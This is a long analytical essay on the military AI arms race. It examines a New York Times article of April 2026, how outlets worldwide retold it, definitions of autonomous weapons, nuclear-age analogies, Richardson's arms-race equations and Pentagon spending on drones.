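# "Mutually automated destruction": the nuclear-age comparison for the AI weapons race

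## What the New York Times reported in April 2026

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that steer themselves. Homing torpedoes date from the Second World War, and since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can fire on an incoming missile without a sailor's order. In the 2020s engineers built software that can recognise a tank in a video feed, fly an aircraft that has lost its radio link, and sort more intelligence than a room of analysts could read. The United States, China, Russia and a growing number of smaller powers are now building weapons around that software. Commentators often call the contest an AI arms race, and they often explain it by comparing it to the nuclear one.

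On 12 April 2026 the New York Times published "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race", a widely circulated article by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano. They write that rival states are rushing to build weapons that can find and attack targets with little human help, that each state's progress leads the others to move faster, and that people are only starting to understand what they are building.

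### The parade and the American response

Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano begin with a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. China displayed autonomous drones there that could fly into battle beside fighter jets, according to a post on the university course blog *Writing, Rhetoric, and AI* (2026). Such drones are appealing mostly because they are easier to replace than crewed jets. A modern fighter can cost about $100 million, and its pilot takes years to train. A drone without a cockpit can be much cheaper, and a commander can risk losing it. The pilot in the lead jet assigns tasks, and the drones' software does the flying.

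Pentagon officials studied the parade and were worried. They believed that "America's program for unmanned combat drones was lagging China's," according to the article, which Torre News quotes in *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026). The Turkish news site Harici, in *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, attributes the assessment to three sources in defence and intelligence agencies and extends it to Russia.

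A parade is weak evidence for a claim about autonomy. Analysts can measure the wingspan of a drone on a truck, look at its air intakes and guess at its range, but they cannot see the software that determines whether it is a robotic wingman or a large remote-controlled aeroplane. The officials may well have had secret intelligence too, but the reason made public was the parade.

The United States responded quickly. According to Harici, officials urged defence companies to speed up, and Anduril, a young American arms maker, began producing AI-backed, self-flying drones early in 2026, three months ahead of schedule. The Pentagon also asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. Nine days after the article appeared, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) that the next budget request set aside $75 billion for drones and technologies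 to counter them. Of this, $54.6 billion would go to a little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had in the current year. The two totals are not strictly comparable, since the larger one includes defences against drones, and Congress would still have to approve the money. Even so, by the end of the month, $13 billion was far too low a measure of American effort.

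On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained: a nominee for commander is due on President Trump's desk by 7 January 2027, and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate his existing powers if no law is passed. The memo describes the mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones spent on them.

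This shows that the Pentagon's leaders were acting as if America were behind, though it doesn't prove that it was. Some American military writers think the problem is purchasing more than engineering. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, argues that American acquisition "cannot match the adaptation tempo China demonstrates". That could be true even if the best American drone were better than the best Chinese one, because the claim is about how fast an army can buy, field and revise equipment.

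### A race with many runners

In Harici's retelling, the Times reporters list Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran as heavy investors in military AI, after the two leading powers, and say that France, Germany and Poland are also arming. World Trade Scanner's *AI Controlled Drones Boom in World Market*, a bullet-point digest on the same topics, adds Britain. It also reports that Russia has been fitting autonomous targeting to the Lancet, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Ukraine has turned hobbyists' drones into lethal weapons with some autonomy.

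The war in Ukraine matters to the story because other countries can learn from watching it. A US Army paper, T2COM (2025), calls it the largest and most visible testing ground for military AI in modern conflict, and describes China, Iran and North Korea as studying it. A state that isn't fighting can still learn from the war which guidance software survives jamming. Outsiders could learn much less about nuclear weapons in this way.

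The reporters write that it is hard to say who is ahead. This is compatible with the officials' conclusion that the United States was lagging, because that conclusion concerned only combat drones and one rival. The AI arms race also includes targeting software, cheap attack drones, the chips that run them and the factories that mass-produce them, and a country can lead in one of these while trailing in another. It is also unclear what winning would mean. The reporters write that governments are stocking their arsenals for a war of drone against drone and algorithm against algorithm. Major powers have never fought such a war against each other.

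Much of the concern in the article is about what would happen if they did. Programmes such as the Pentagon's Project Maven already use software to help pick targets, and the software may propose them faster than anyone can check them. Machines do not tire, so their attacks need not pause when human crews would have to sleep. If both sides let their weapons react at machine speed, a skirmish could escalate before a commander understood it, roughly as happened in a wargame at RAND, an American research institute. How much weight these fears deserve depends on what the person in charge still does, and public discussion of this is often confused.

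### What counts as autonomous, and where the person stands

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The most detailed definition is the US Department of Defense's. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition depends on whether the weapon or a person chooses the targets, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

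Whether a weapon is autonomous under this definition depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator can select one object or one particular group, such as a given formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a type of object is not enough. An officer who marks a column of tanks on a road and launches a missile that steers itself into one of them has selected the target. If the officer instead sends a drone over a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, the officer has only described the target and the drone selects it. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, though the officer might sincerely say that a human had made the decision.

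People in the field describe the human part by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. A pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it. The missile finds its own way, but only to the target the pilot chose.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can stop it. A ship's defensive gun tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off.
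- With a human *out of the loop*, nobody has a part in the attack once the system is running. A drone launched toward enemy territory searches for radar signals and dives on the first transmitter that matches, with no one able to call it back.

The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon" covers both the gun and the radar-hunting drone. In ordinary speech, people often use it only for the drone, which is one reason officials and their critics misunderstand each other. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, criticizes writers for routinely conflating the categories.

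A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. It might compare this morning's satellite image with last week's, notice new vehicles beside a warehouse, match them with intercepted radio traffic and list the building as a likely command post. An officer then accepts or rejects the entry. A human is in the loop and the program fires nothing, but it does much of the target selection. Software that is not part of a weapon falls outside the Pentagon's directive. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS proposes to change that by treating the whole chain of software, from sensor feeds to the decision to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

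American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that judgment can lie in the decision about when, where and why to release the weapon. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A supervised gun that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles is exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under this directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That is wrong in the ordinary sense of the phrase, because the directive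 sets out how the military may get approval for weapons with no human in the loop.

Other governments use different terms. British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Although the phrases sound similar, a military could satisfy some of them by having a person approve every shot and others by having a person approve the mission the day before.

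Shortly before the article appeared, the difference had set off a public fight. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The most careful definition available came under revision within two months of the article, when Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains it.

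### The headline and the history behind it

The headline is a pun on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because neither could survive the retaliation. That condition developed slowly, which is relevant to judging the comparison.

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and dropped two more on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt write that the American monopoly lasted four years before Soviet scientists reached parity, and that the balance of terror then gave rise to mutually assured destruction. "Parity" overstates the Soviet position in 1949, because the Soviet Union had shown that it could build a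 bomb but would not have a force that could destroy the United States for years.

Mutual destruction also required what strategists call second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate. Without it, having the bomb can make a crisis more dangerous. If each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, whoever strikes first may wipe out the other's force, so both have a reason to hurry. But if a country has 1,000 warheads and hides enough of them in submarines and hardened silos that even a very successful first strike would destroy only 900, the remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities. The attacker gains nothing by going first, and if both sides have such forces, neither has a reason to hurry. The superpowers built them over the late 1950s and the 1960s. American officials called the goal "assured destruction". The strategist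 Donald Brennan, a critic, popularised the version with "mutual" in front, partly because its initials spelled MAD.

Mutually assured destruction is meant to keep the peace by making leaders certain that an attack would lead to their own destruction. The pun in the Times headline replaces "assured" with "automated", which describes how the destruction would happen but leaves out the certainty that is supposed to hold leaders back. Some people, including Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argue that AI weapons can still deter war.

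The article's headline evokes the tense stability of the 1960s, but in the text the reporters mention a comparison with the 1940s, when nuclear weapons were new. There was a race in the 1940s but no mutually assured destruction. At first only one power had the bomb, and even when a second got it, neither had a force that could survive an attack and destroy the other. No one had yet worked out what the new weapons were for or how to avoid using them. The comparison to the 1940s is more alarming and, I think, more accurate.

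The reporters do not say who made the comparison. Possible sources include Hendrycks, Schmidt and the Scale AI chief Alexandr Wang, who a year earlier had proposed a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction", which the Daily Caller News Foundation covered in *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. But their proposal was about the development of the most advanced AI systems, with states holding each other back by threatening to sabotage such projects, and not about battlefield drones. Without an attribution, readers cannot tell whether the comparison comes from nuclear historians, arms makers or other journalists, each of whom would mean something different by it.

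In Harici's paraphrase, Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano also contrast the two, saying that the consequences of the atomic bomb were clearly known, while the world is only beginning to realise what AI can do in war. This is accurate about the bomb's destructive power. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that one aircraft could destroy a city, and no demonstration of an AI weapon has been nearly as clear. The contrast is less accurate about strategy, since governments spent more than a decade working out what the bomb meant for war and diplomacy. The nuclear rivals could also check on each other more easily than AI rivals can now. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, but a software update releases no debris to detect.

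### Who stands behind which claim

The strength of the article's evidence varies considerably. Some of it comes from named sources, including Luckey; Emelia Probasco of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that lists *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) among its press appearances; Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, who raises an objection; and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and former head of the Pentagon's AI work, who gives a warning. Readers can look up what these people have written and what they stand to gain. Luckey may be right, but his company sells the weapons he recommends, so his word alone is weak evidence.

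The claim that drew the most attention, that America was lagging, rests on officials whom the reporters do not name. Anonymity is normal here, since people who handle intelligence can lose their jobs for discussing it, but outsiders cannot test the claim. Agreement among three sources strengthens it, unless all three had read the same assessment. The claim also came from a government that was about to ask for a record sum for drones. American officials have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead.

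Public events and documents make up the rest: the parade, the budget request, and agreements such as the 2024 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Anyone can check these, but they show intentions more readily than abilities. For China, there is better public evidence than a parade. In February 2026 CSET published a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024, which record what it was trying to buy. The requests don't prove that the military received what it asked for, but it has less reason to bluff in them than in a parade.

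## How outlets around the world retold the article

Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano were fairly careful to show who had told them what. Within two days of publication, editors had translated their article into Arabic, summarised it in Turkey and India, and cut it down to bullet points for a trade publication. Nearly all the retellings kept the American fear of falling behind, but they often left out the names of the people who made claims or raised doubts.

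### Copies and near-copies

On 13 April the site Noon Post published the most faithful version, a full, credited Arabic translation titled *التدمير الآلي المتبادل* (Frenkel, 2026). The headline, which means "mutual automated destruction", keeps the pun but weakens it slightly, because the adjectives come in a different order from the Arabic phrase for mutually assured destruction. The translators attribute to Palmer Luckey the claim that Russia, China and the United States are building AI arms as a deterrent, and they attribute the warnings to the people who gave them. They make one significant error, saying that Project Maven completely eliminates the delay between identifying a target and destroying it, where the reporters wrote that it had "all but" eliminated the delay.

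World Trade Scanner also printed the whole text, below a bullet-point digest that misrepresents Luckey. In one bullet, he notes that deterrence may work but "assumes rationality, which A.I. systems may erode". Luckey, an arms maker who recommends AI weapons as a way to prevent war, argued only that deterrence may work. The objection about rationality was the reporters' rebuttal, so the digest makes him appear to doubt his own argument.

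StrategyPage's *AI Equipped Weapons Proliferating* (2026), published a month later on 10 May, follows the Times article almost paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the newspaper. Much of the rewording is harmless, if odd, such as changing "mutually assured destruction" to "mutually assured annihilation". It still dates the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a security risk to "last month", which was right in April but not in May.

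StrategyPage does more damage by leaving out names. It first states Luckey's claim about deterrence as fact, then credits his argument to "some officials", although Luckey holds no office. It also prints Michael Horowitz's objection, that nobody talks about an electricity arms race, as if it were its own. RAND's analysts wrote that the speed of autonomous systems "led to" inadvertent escalation in one exercise. StrategyPage leaves out RAND and writes that speed "can lead to" it, which turns the result of one exercise into a general claim.

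*Global AI weapons race intensifies as nations invest in autonomous warfare systems*, from the Indian technology publisher The Mainstream, is much shorter but makes the same mistake of presenting "mutually assured destruction" as the purpose of all three powers, without naming Luckey. It also quotes Jack Shanahan's warning about untested systems, a line of Vladimir Putin's and one of Pete Hegseth's without naming the speakers.

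### "US losing"

The officials in the Times article put China ahead only in combat drones, and Russia only in building factories for advanced ones.

Harici retold the article under a headline in which the Pentagon warns that China and Russia lead the United States in autonomous weapons development. Further down, it reported that the leader is hard to determine. Harici also added material of its own, including Putin's 10 April order for a national plan to introduce AI across Russia.

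Torre News drops the doubt and opens by saying that the United States has fallen behind both rivals in developing AI-powered drones. This turns Russia's lead in factories into a lead in the drones themselves. The quotations are genuine, but some are used out of context. Torre News applies the reporters' criticism of slow Pentagon purchasing to the present effort to catch up, when it was about Project Maven's early years. It also says the Times cited a Chinese drone called the Jiutian, which can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller ones. The Times described such an aircraft without naming it and wrote of "dozens". Torre News omits the robot tank that Russia tested in Syria, which lost its signal and missed its targets.

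This version probably began with RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On the same day, the Indian news app Inshorts carried a summary by Gupta (2026), *US falls behind Russia and China in AI drone race*, which has the same lead and some of the same quoted fragments, and refers readers to RT for the rest. If so, some Indian readers learned of American officials' worries through Russian state media, without the uncertainty. RT may not have had a propaganda motive, since "America is losing" makes a good headline anywhere and Harici arrived at nearly the same one.

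### Deadlier than nuclear weapons

The most alarming retelling came through WION, an Indian television channel that broadcast a video on the subject on 14 April. According to the summary in Guava News' *AI Arms Race Intensifies* (2026), experts warn that autonomous weapons could make future wars "more lethal than nuclear conflicts". The Bulgarian site Fakti.bg then used the idea in its headline, *Artificial intelligence could make war deadlier than nuclear weapons*, and credited WION.

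Neither text mentions the Times, but both use the phrase "mutually automated destruction". Fakti.bg also repeats much of the article's detail, some of it outdated or garbled. The Times reported that Russian planners set a goal in 2014 of making 30 percent of their combat power autonomous by 2025. Fakti.bg writes that Russia "aims" for 30 percent, although the deadline has passed. It also calls Palantir, the company that runs Maven, a developer of "martial arts software", presumably a mistranslation of "warfare".

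Officials told the Times reporters that AI would make battles faster and more unpredictable. That is a reason to worry about how a war might start, but nobody in the article claimed that AI weapons would be deadlier than nuclear ones.

### Who made the comparison?

Several outlets supplied a source for the nuclear comparison, which the Times reporters had left unattributed. Harici attributes it to the Times itself. *The New Frontier* (2026), on the AI site Creati.ai, attributes it to "industry experts" and changes the period from the 1940s to the Cold War. AI Directory's *US, China, Russia ramp up competition over AI weapons* attributes it to "many officials", and Guava News to "experts". None names a person. All four versions most likely come from the same vague sentence in the Times article, though a reader who saw them all might reasonably conclude that officials, experts and a newspaper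 had reached the same view independently.

The table compares seven retellings.

| Outlet | Headline | Nuclear comparison | Luckey's claim | Warnings | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon Post | "Mutual automated destruction" (in Arabic) | Ninth paragraph | Attributed to him | Kept, with names | China in combat drones; overall unclear |
| World Trade Scanner | "AI Controlled Drones Boom in World Market" | Second sentence | Attributed, but garbled in the digest | Kept | China in combat drones and manufacturing; overall unclear |
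| StrategyPage | "AI Equipped Weapons Proliferating" | Ninth paragraph | Stated as fact | Kept, names removed | China in combat drones; overall unclear |
| The Mainstream | "Global AI weapons race intensifies…" | Fifth paragraph | Stated as fact | Kept, names removed | China in combat drones |
| Harici | "Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US…" | Ninth paragraph | Absent | Dropped | China and Russia in the headline; unclear in the text |
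| Torre News | "US losing AI drone race to Russia and China" | Absent | Absent | Dropped | China and Russia |
| Fakti.bg | "Artificial intelligence could make war deadlier than nuclear weapons" | Opening lines | Absent | Kept, names removed | China in manufacturing; no overall leader |

Only two of the seven outlets open with the nuclear comparison, and Torre News leaves it out. All seven mention the idea of a race. Outlets that copied the article closely kept the most of its warnings, and those with headlines about America losing kept the least. Most of the outlets, including those in Turkey and India, published in English, so they are weak evidence of what people read in Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

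### Nuclear language was already common

The comparison may have been easy to drop because it was no longer news. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, referring to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects these examples and argues that "AI is like nuclear weapons" has won out over dozens of other analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

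Wright's department, which also maintains America's nuclear warheads, went further in a post on X: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the post and pairs it with an opinion piece by New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who called on the United States and China to regulate AI together, much as the world used to regulate nuclear weapons.

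The department and Friedman drew on the same history and reached nearly opposite conclusions, so the nuclear comparison doesn't settle which approach to AI is right. The Manhattan Project was a secret crash programme to get the bomb before Germany did, and an official who thinks of AI that way will want money and speed. Arms control came later, when rivals who already had bombs agreed to count and limit them. An official who thinks of those treaties will want inspectors and talks with Beijing.

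Most of these speakers also meant something other than drones. The commission wanted the most capable general AI systems. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, examines whether the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might be a turning point like the first atomic test. The Times article applied the comparison to weapons that armies are already buying. A reader who had heard about Manhattan Projects for two years could easily have taken these comparisons for a single claim.

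Some specialists dislike the comparison in any form. Mallory Stewart, who was the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control under President Biden, told Angry Planet that nuclear danger is easier to grasp because "it's not an evolving risk". Stewart said that weapons programmes change but the underlying capacity of a nuclear weapon doesn't, whereas an AI system's does. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the hope that deterrence will keep the race to build human-level AI safe. It argues that states will keep racing even at a high risk of catastrophe because they think certain defeat is worse.

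The Times had already told the story of American decline in December 2025, when its editorial board ran a series called "Overmatched". DroneXL (2025) describes the series as a warning that the United States was falling dangerously behind China and Russia in a new arms race over cheap, autonomous drone swarms. Writers have continued to use nuclear language since the April article. The political scientist Paul Bracken published *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* in September 2026 (Bracken, 2026), and Biddle (2026) discussed an incident between the two nuclear powers in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*.

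### Does talk of an arms race change policy?

Critics think that calling the competition a race does harm. Officials who believe they are in a race see a month of testing as lost time, and a safety rule that binds only their own side as an advantage for the enemy. In a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that the supposed race now serves to boost the technology industry and to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI, while companies win favour by promising unproven technology. Stewart similarly worries that an arms-racing posture combined with a retreat from regulation will make AI's other problems worse.

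Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has made an argument very close to the reasoning Khlaaf describes. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, quotes him as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on excessive regulation and bureaucracy. His company would gain from lighter rules. The quotation isn't evidence that anyone in government acted on the argument. Hegseth has called the buying of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow" and ordered changes to put the military "on a wartime footing", but he might have wanted those changes whatever newspapers called the contest.

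None of these critics measured the effect. A good experiment would give officials the same facts about Chinese drones, described to some as an arms race and to others as modernisation, and compare how much testing each group would skip. Even then, officials might choose differently in a budget meeting than in a survey.

The missile gap of the late 1950s is suggestive. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. After he took office, his administration found that the gap did not exist, but it expanded the American missile force anyway. Kennedy may have found it awkward to stop after warning so loudly. But there was also a crisis over Berlin, and the air force wanted even more missiles, so it is hard to say how much the language contributed.

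The obvious reply to the critics is that the spending is real. The $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a better measure of AI spending than the whole defence budget, which also covers salaries, fuel and ships. The Brennan Center, a critic of the buildup, puts that budget at $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, more than 13 percent above the year before.

In an arms race, rivals react to each other as well as spend, and there is some sign that they are doing so with combat drones. A defence official told The New York Times that Anduril's early start on production was part of an effort to close the gap with China. "Arms race" seems a fair name for that. The term fits less well when an army buys software to schedule truck repairs, which Horowitz's comparison with electricity describes better.

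But this reply shows only that the phrase is often accurate. Khlaaf and Stewart are worried about what people do after hearing it. An official who correctly believes that China is building quickly could still be wrong to cancel a test because of it. Shanahan gave the Times much the same warning, that each side might field unproven systems because it suspects the other of hiding something. Torre News covered the race but left out this warning.

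## Why rival states keep building AI weapons

A government can end up in an arms race without wanting one. Suppose China builds drones to defend its coast against the American navy. The Pentagon sees them as a force for attacking Taiwan, so it buys more drones to protect its ships. China sees those as preparation for an attack and orders more of its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which arms in reply. Both governments may end up poorer and no safer, even if they are honest about their intentions.

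John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis, another political scientist, pointed out that some weapons make it worse than others. The dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and when a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A minefield, for example, threatens only those who enter it. AI weapons are much harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Software that helps a drone recognise a warship works equally well in defence and attack, and a gun that shoots down drones over an airbase can also protect advancing troops. Even software that doesn't fire weapons can cause alarm, since some Chinese strategists fear it could help the United States find China's nuclear missiles.

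### Richardson's equations

The security dilemma explains why rivals react to each other, but not whether the reactions die down or feed on themselves. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, worked on that problem in the 1930s. He described two rivals with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the amounts of weaponry the first and second states have, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts change. The term ay means that the first state builds faster the more its rival has, and a measures how strongly it reacts. The term mx is the slowing effect of cost and fatigue, which grows with the first state's own arsenal. The constant g, which Richardson called a grievance, covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arsenal, such as ambition or an old quarrel. The letters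 b, n and h are the corresponding values for the second state.

The race settles down if mn > ab, meaning that the product of the two states' brakes is greater than the product of their reactions. If the states are identical, so that a = b, m = n and g = h, each stops building when ax − mx + g = 0, which gives x = g/(m − a). With a = 0.5 and m = 1, both settle at 2g, twice the weapons that their grievances alone would have produced. If a = 1.2 and m is still 1, every new weapon provokes more building than its cost discourages, and the arsenals grow ever faster, without limit. A real race of that kind would have to end in some way the equations leave out, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or war.

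Now suppose that each side overestimates the other's arsenal by 25 percent. Starting from the old resting point of 2g, each sees a rival with 2.5g and builds up to 2.25g. Each then sees about 2.8g and builds again. They settle at about 2.67g, a third more than before, though neither has become more hostile. If only one state overestimates, both still build more. That state ends up with about 2.36g, and its rival, which judges accurately, responds by building up to 2.18g.

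This is why secrecy matters so much. A planner who can't see the other arsenal will usually guess high, because being unprepared is worse than overspending. But even if overestimates and underestimates were equally common and equally large, they would raise the average level of arms. Two states that underestimate each other by 25 percent settle at 1.6g, a reduction smaller than the increase from an equal overestimate. When a is close to 1, a wrong guess can determine whether the race ends at all. With a = 0.9, rivals who see each other's arsenals clearly settle at 10g, but a 25 percent overestimate raises the effective reaction to 1.125, and the buildup no longer has a limit.

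Richardson tested his theory on the years before 1914 and found that the great powers' combined military spending had grown faster as the total rose, much as he expected. He had only a handful of yearly figures, and later attempts to fit the equations to the Cold War gave mixed results. Nobody has measured a or m for AI weapons, and it isn't clear how to count a drone and its targeting program together as a single quantity x. The equations can show what an assumption implies, but they can't forecast what China or the United States will build.

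### Counting bombers and guessing at software

American officials misread a military display long before the Beijing parade of September 2025. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, known in the West as the Bison, over an air show near Moscow. By the usual account, ten passed overhead, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts inferred mass production and projected a fleet of about 800 by 1960. Congress gave the US Air Force more money than President Eisenhower had asked for. The Soviet Union built only a fraction of the projected bombers.

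The missile gap came next. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and some American forecasts were as high as several hundred missiles. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers that could reach the United States.

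Cameras could correct both errors because bombers and missiles were big and had to be kept somewhere. Cameras help much less with software. A factory could quickly switch from making remote-controlled drones to autonomous ones, with no visible difference except in the code.

Public displays reveal even less about what a weapon can do. The New York Times reported that at a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, China, a supplier flew 67 drones in unison while an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. The flight showed that the drones could keep formation, but the film was no evidence that they could destroy a launcher.

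Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar point about the American military to Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield*, saying that with software, unlike ammunition, "you don't really see what is being used". China publishes much less than the Pentagon. Ferguson (2026) argues in an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, that reliable verification is nearly impossible because states can conceal or falsify software and its training data. That may be too pessimistic, since spies and defectors can still report on code. But an overestimate of Chinese software could last much longer than the bomber gap did.

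Jack Shanahan's warning is about what militaries will do in the meantime. He described to the Times an "escalatory spiral" in which each side suspects the other of hiding something and rushes untested weapons into service. Richardson's equations don't cover this danger, because they track only how much each side builds. A state may also test less to save time, even when its budget is flat. A rival that can't see the software can't tell that tests were skipped, so it may overestimate what the system can do.

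### A strategy that rewards speed

The best documentary evidence for Shanahan's worry is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. AI researchers use the term to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

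Much of the strategy is meant to remove delay. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project leader must show progress every month, and officials will measure how quickly the projects deploy their systems.

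The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires testing, and none of this orders anyone to skip it. Removing a blocker might just shorten the queue for the test range. The acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, said in October that he was opening Army ranges to more companies, which should mean more testing. But at the same event, Hegseth told officials, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). An officer whose monthly report measures speed has a reason to treat testing as lost time, even though the directive requires it.

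Judging by its published strategy, the Pentagon was hurrying to keep up with American software companies at least as much as with a foreign army. Hegseth wrote that the pace of commercial innovation was fuelling the race. He mentioned adversaries but named no country, and he claimed that the United States was already ahead of them in adopting military AI. A classified annex may be more specific about China.

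*Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a persistent American emphasis on deploying quickly. It also notes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted to senators in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Fudan's academics don't speak for the Chinese military, but planners in Beijing can read the same documents. If they conclude that the Americans are putting speed before testing, they have a reason to hurry too.

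### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress offered

In Richardson's model, m is the cost that slows a state down. In Washington, Congress does much of that work.

The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, which is the "more than $13 billion" in the Times article. For fiscal 2027 it requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related supply, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That looks like a fourfold rise in one year, but the categories changed. Oliverio gives this breakdown of the later sum:

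| Purpose | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

The earlier request of $13.4 billion excluded defences against drones, for which the Pentagon had sought a separate $3.1 billion. Excluding those defences, the new request is $39.2 billion, about three times the earlier one. Collaborative autonomy, the budget line closest to what most people mean by military AI, is about a twelfth of the total, though some of the uncrewed vehicles will also carry AI.

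Most of the money also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Pentagon was relying on it for most of the nearly $55 billion planned for its drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that nearly all the money for the Drone Dominance programme was reconciliation funding too. In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, as a one-time investment to take the military from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions.

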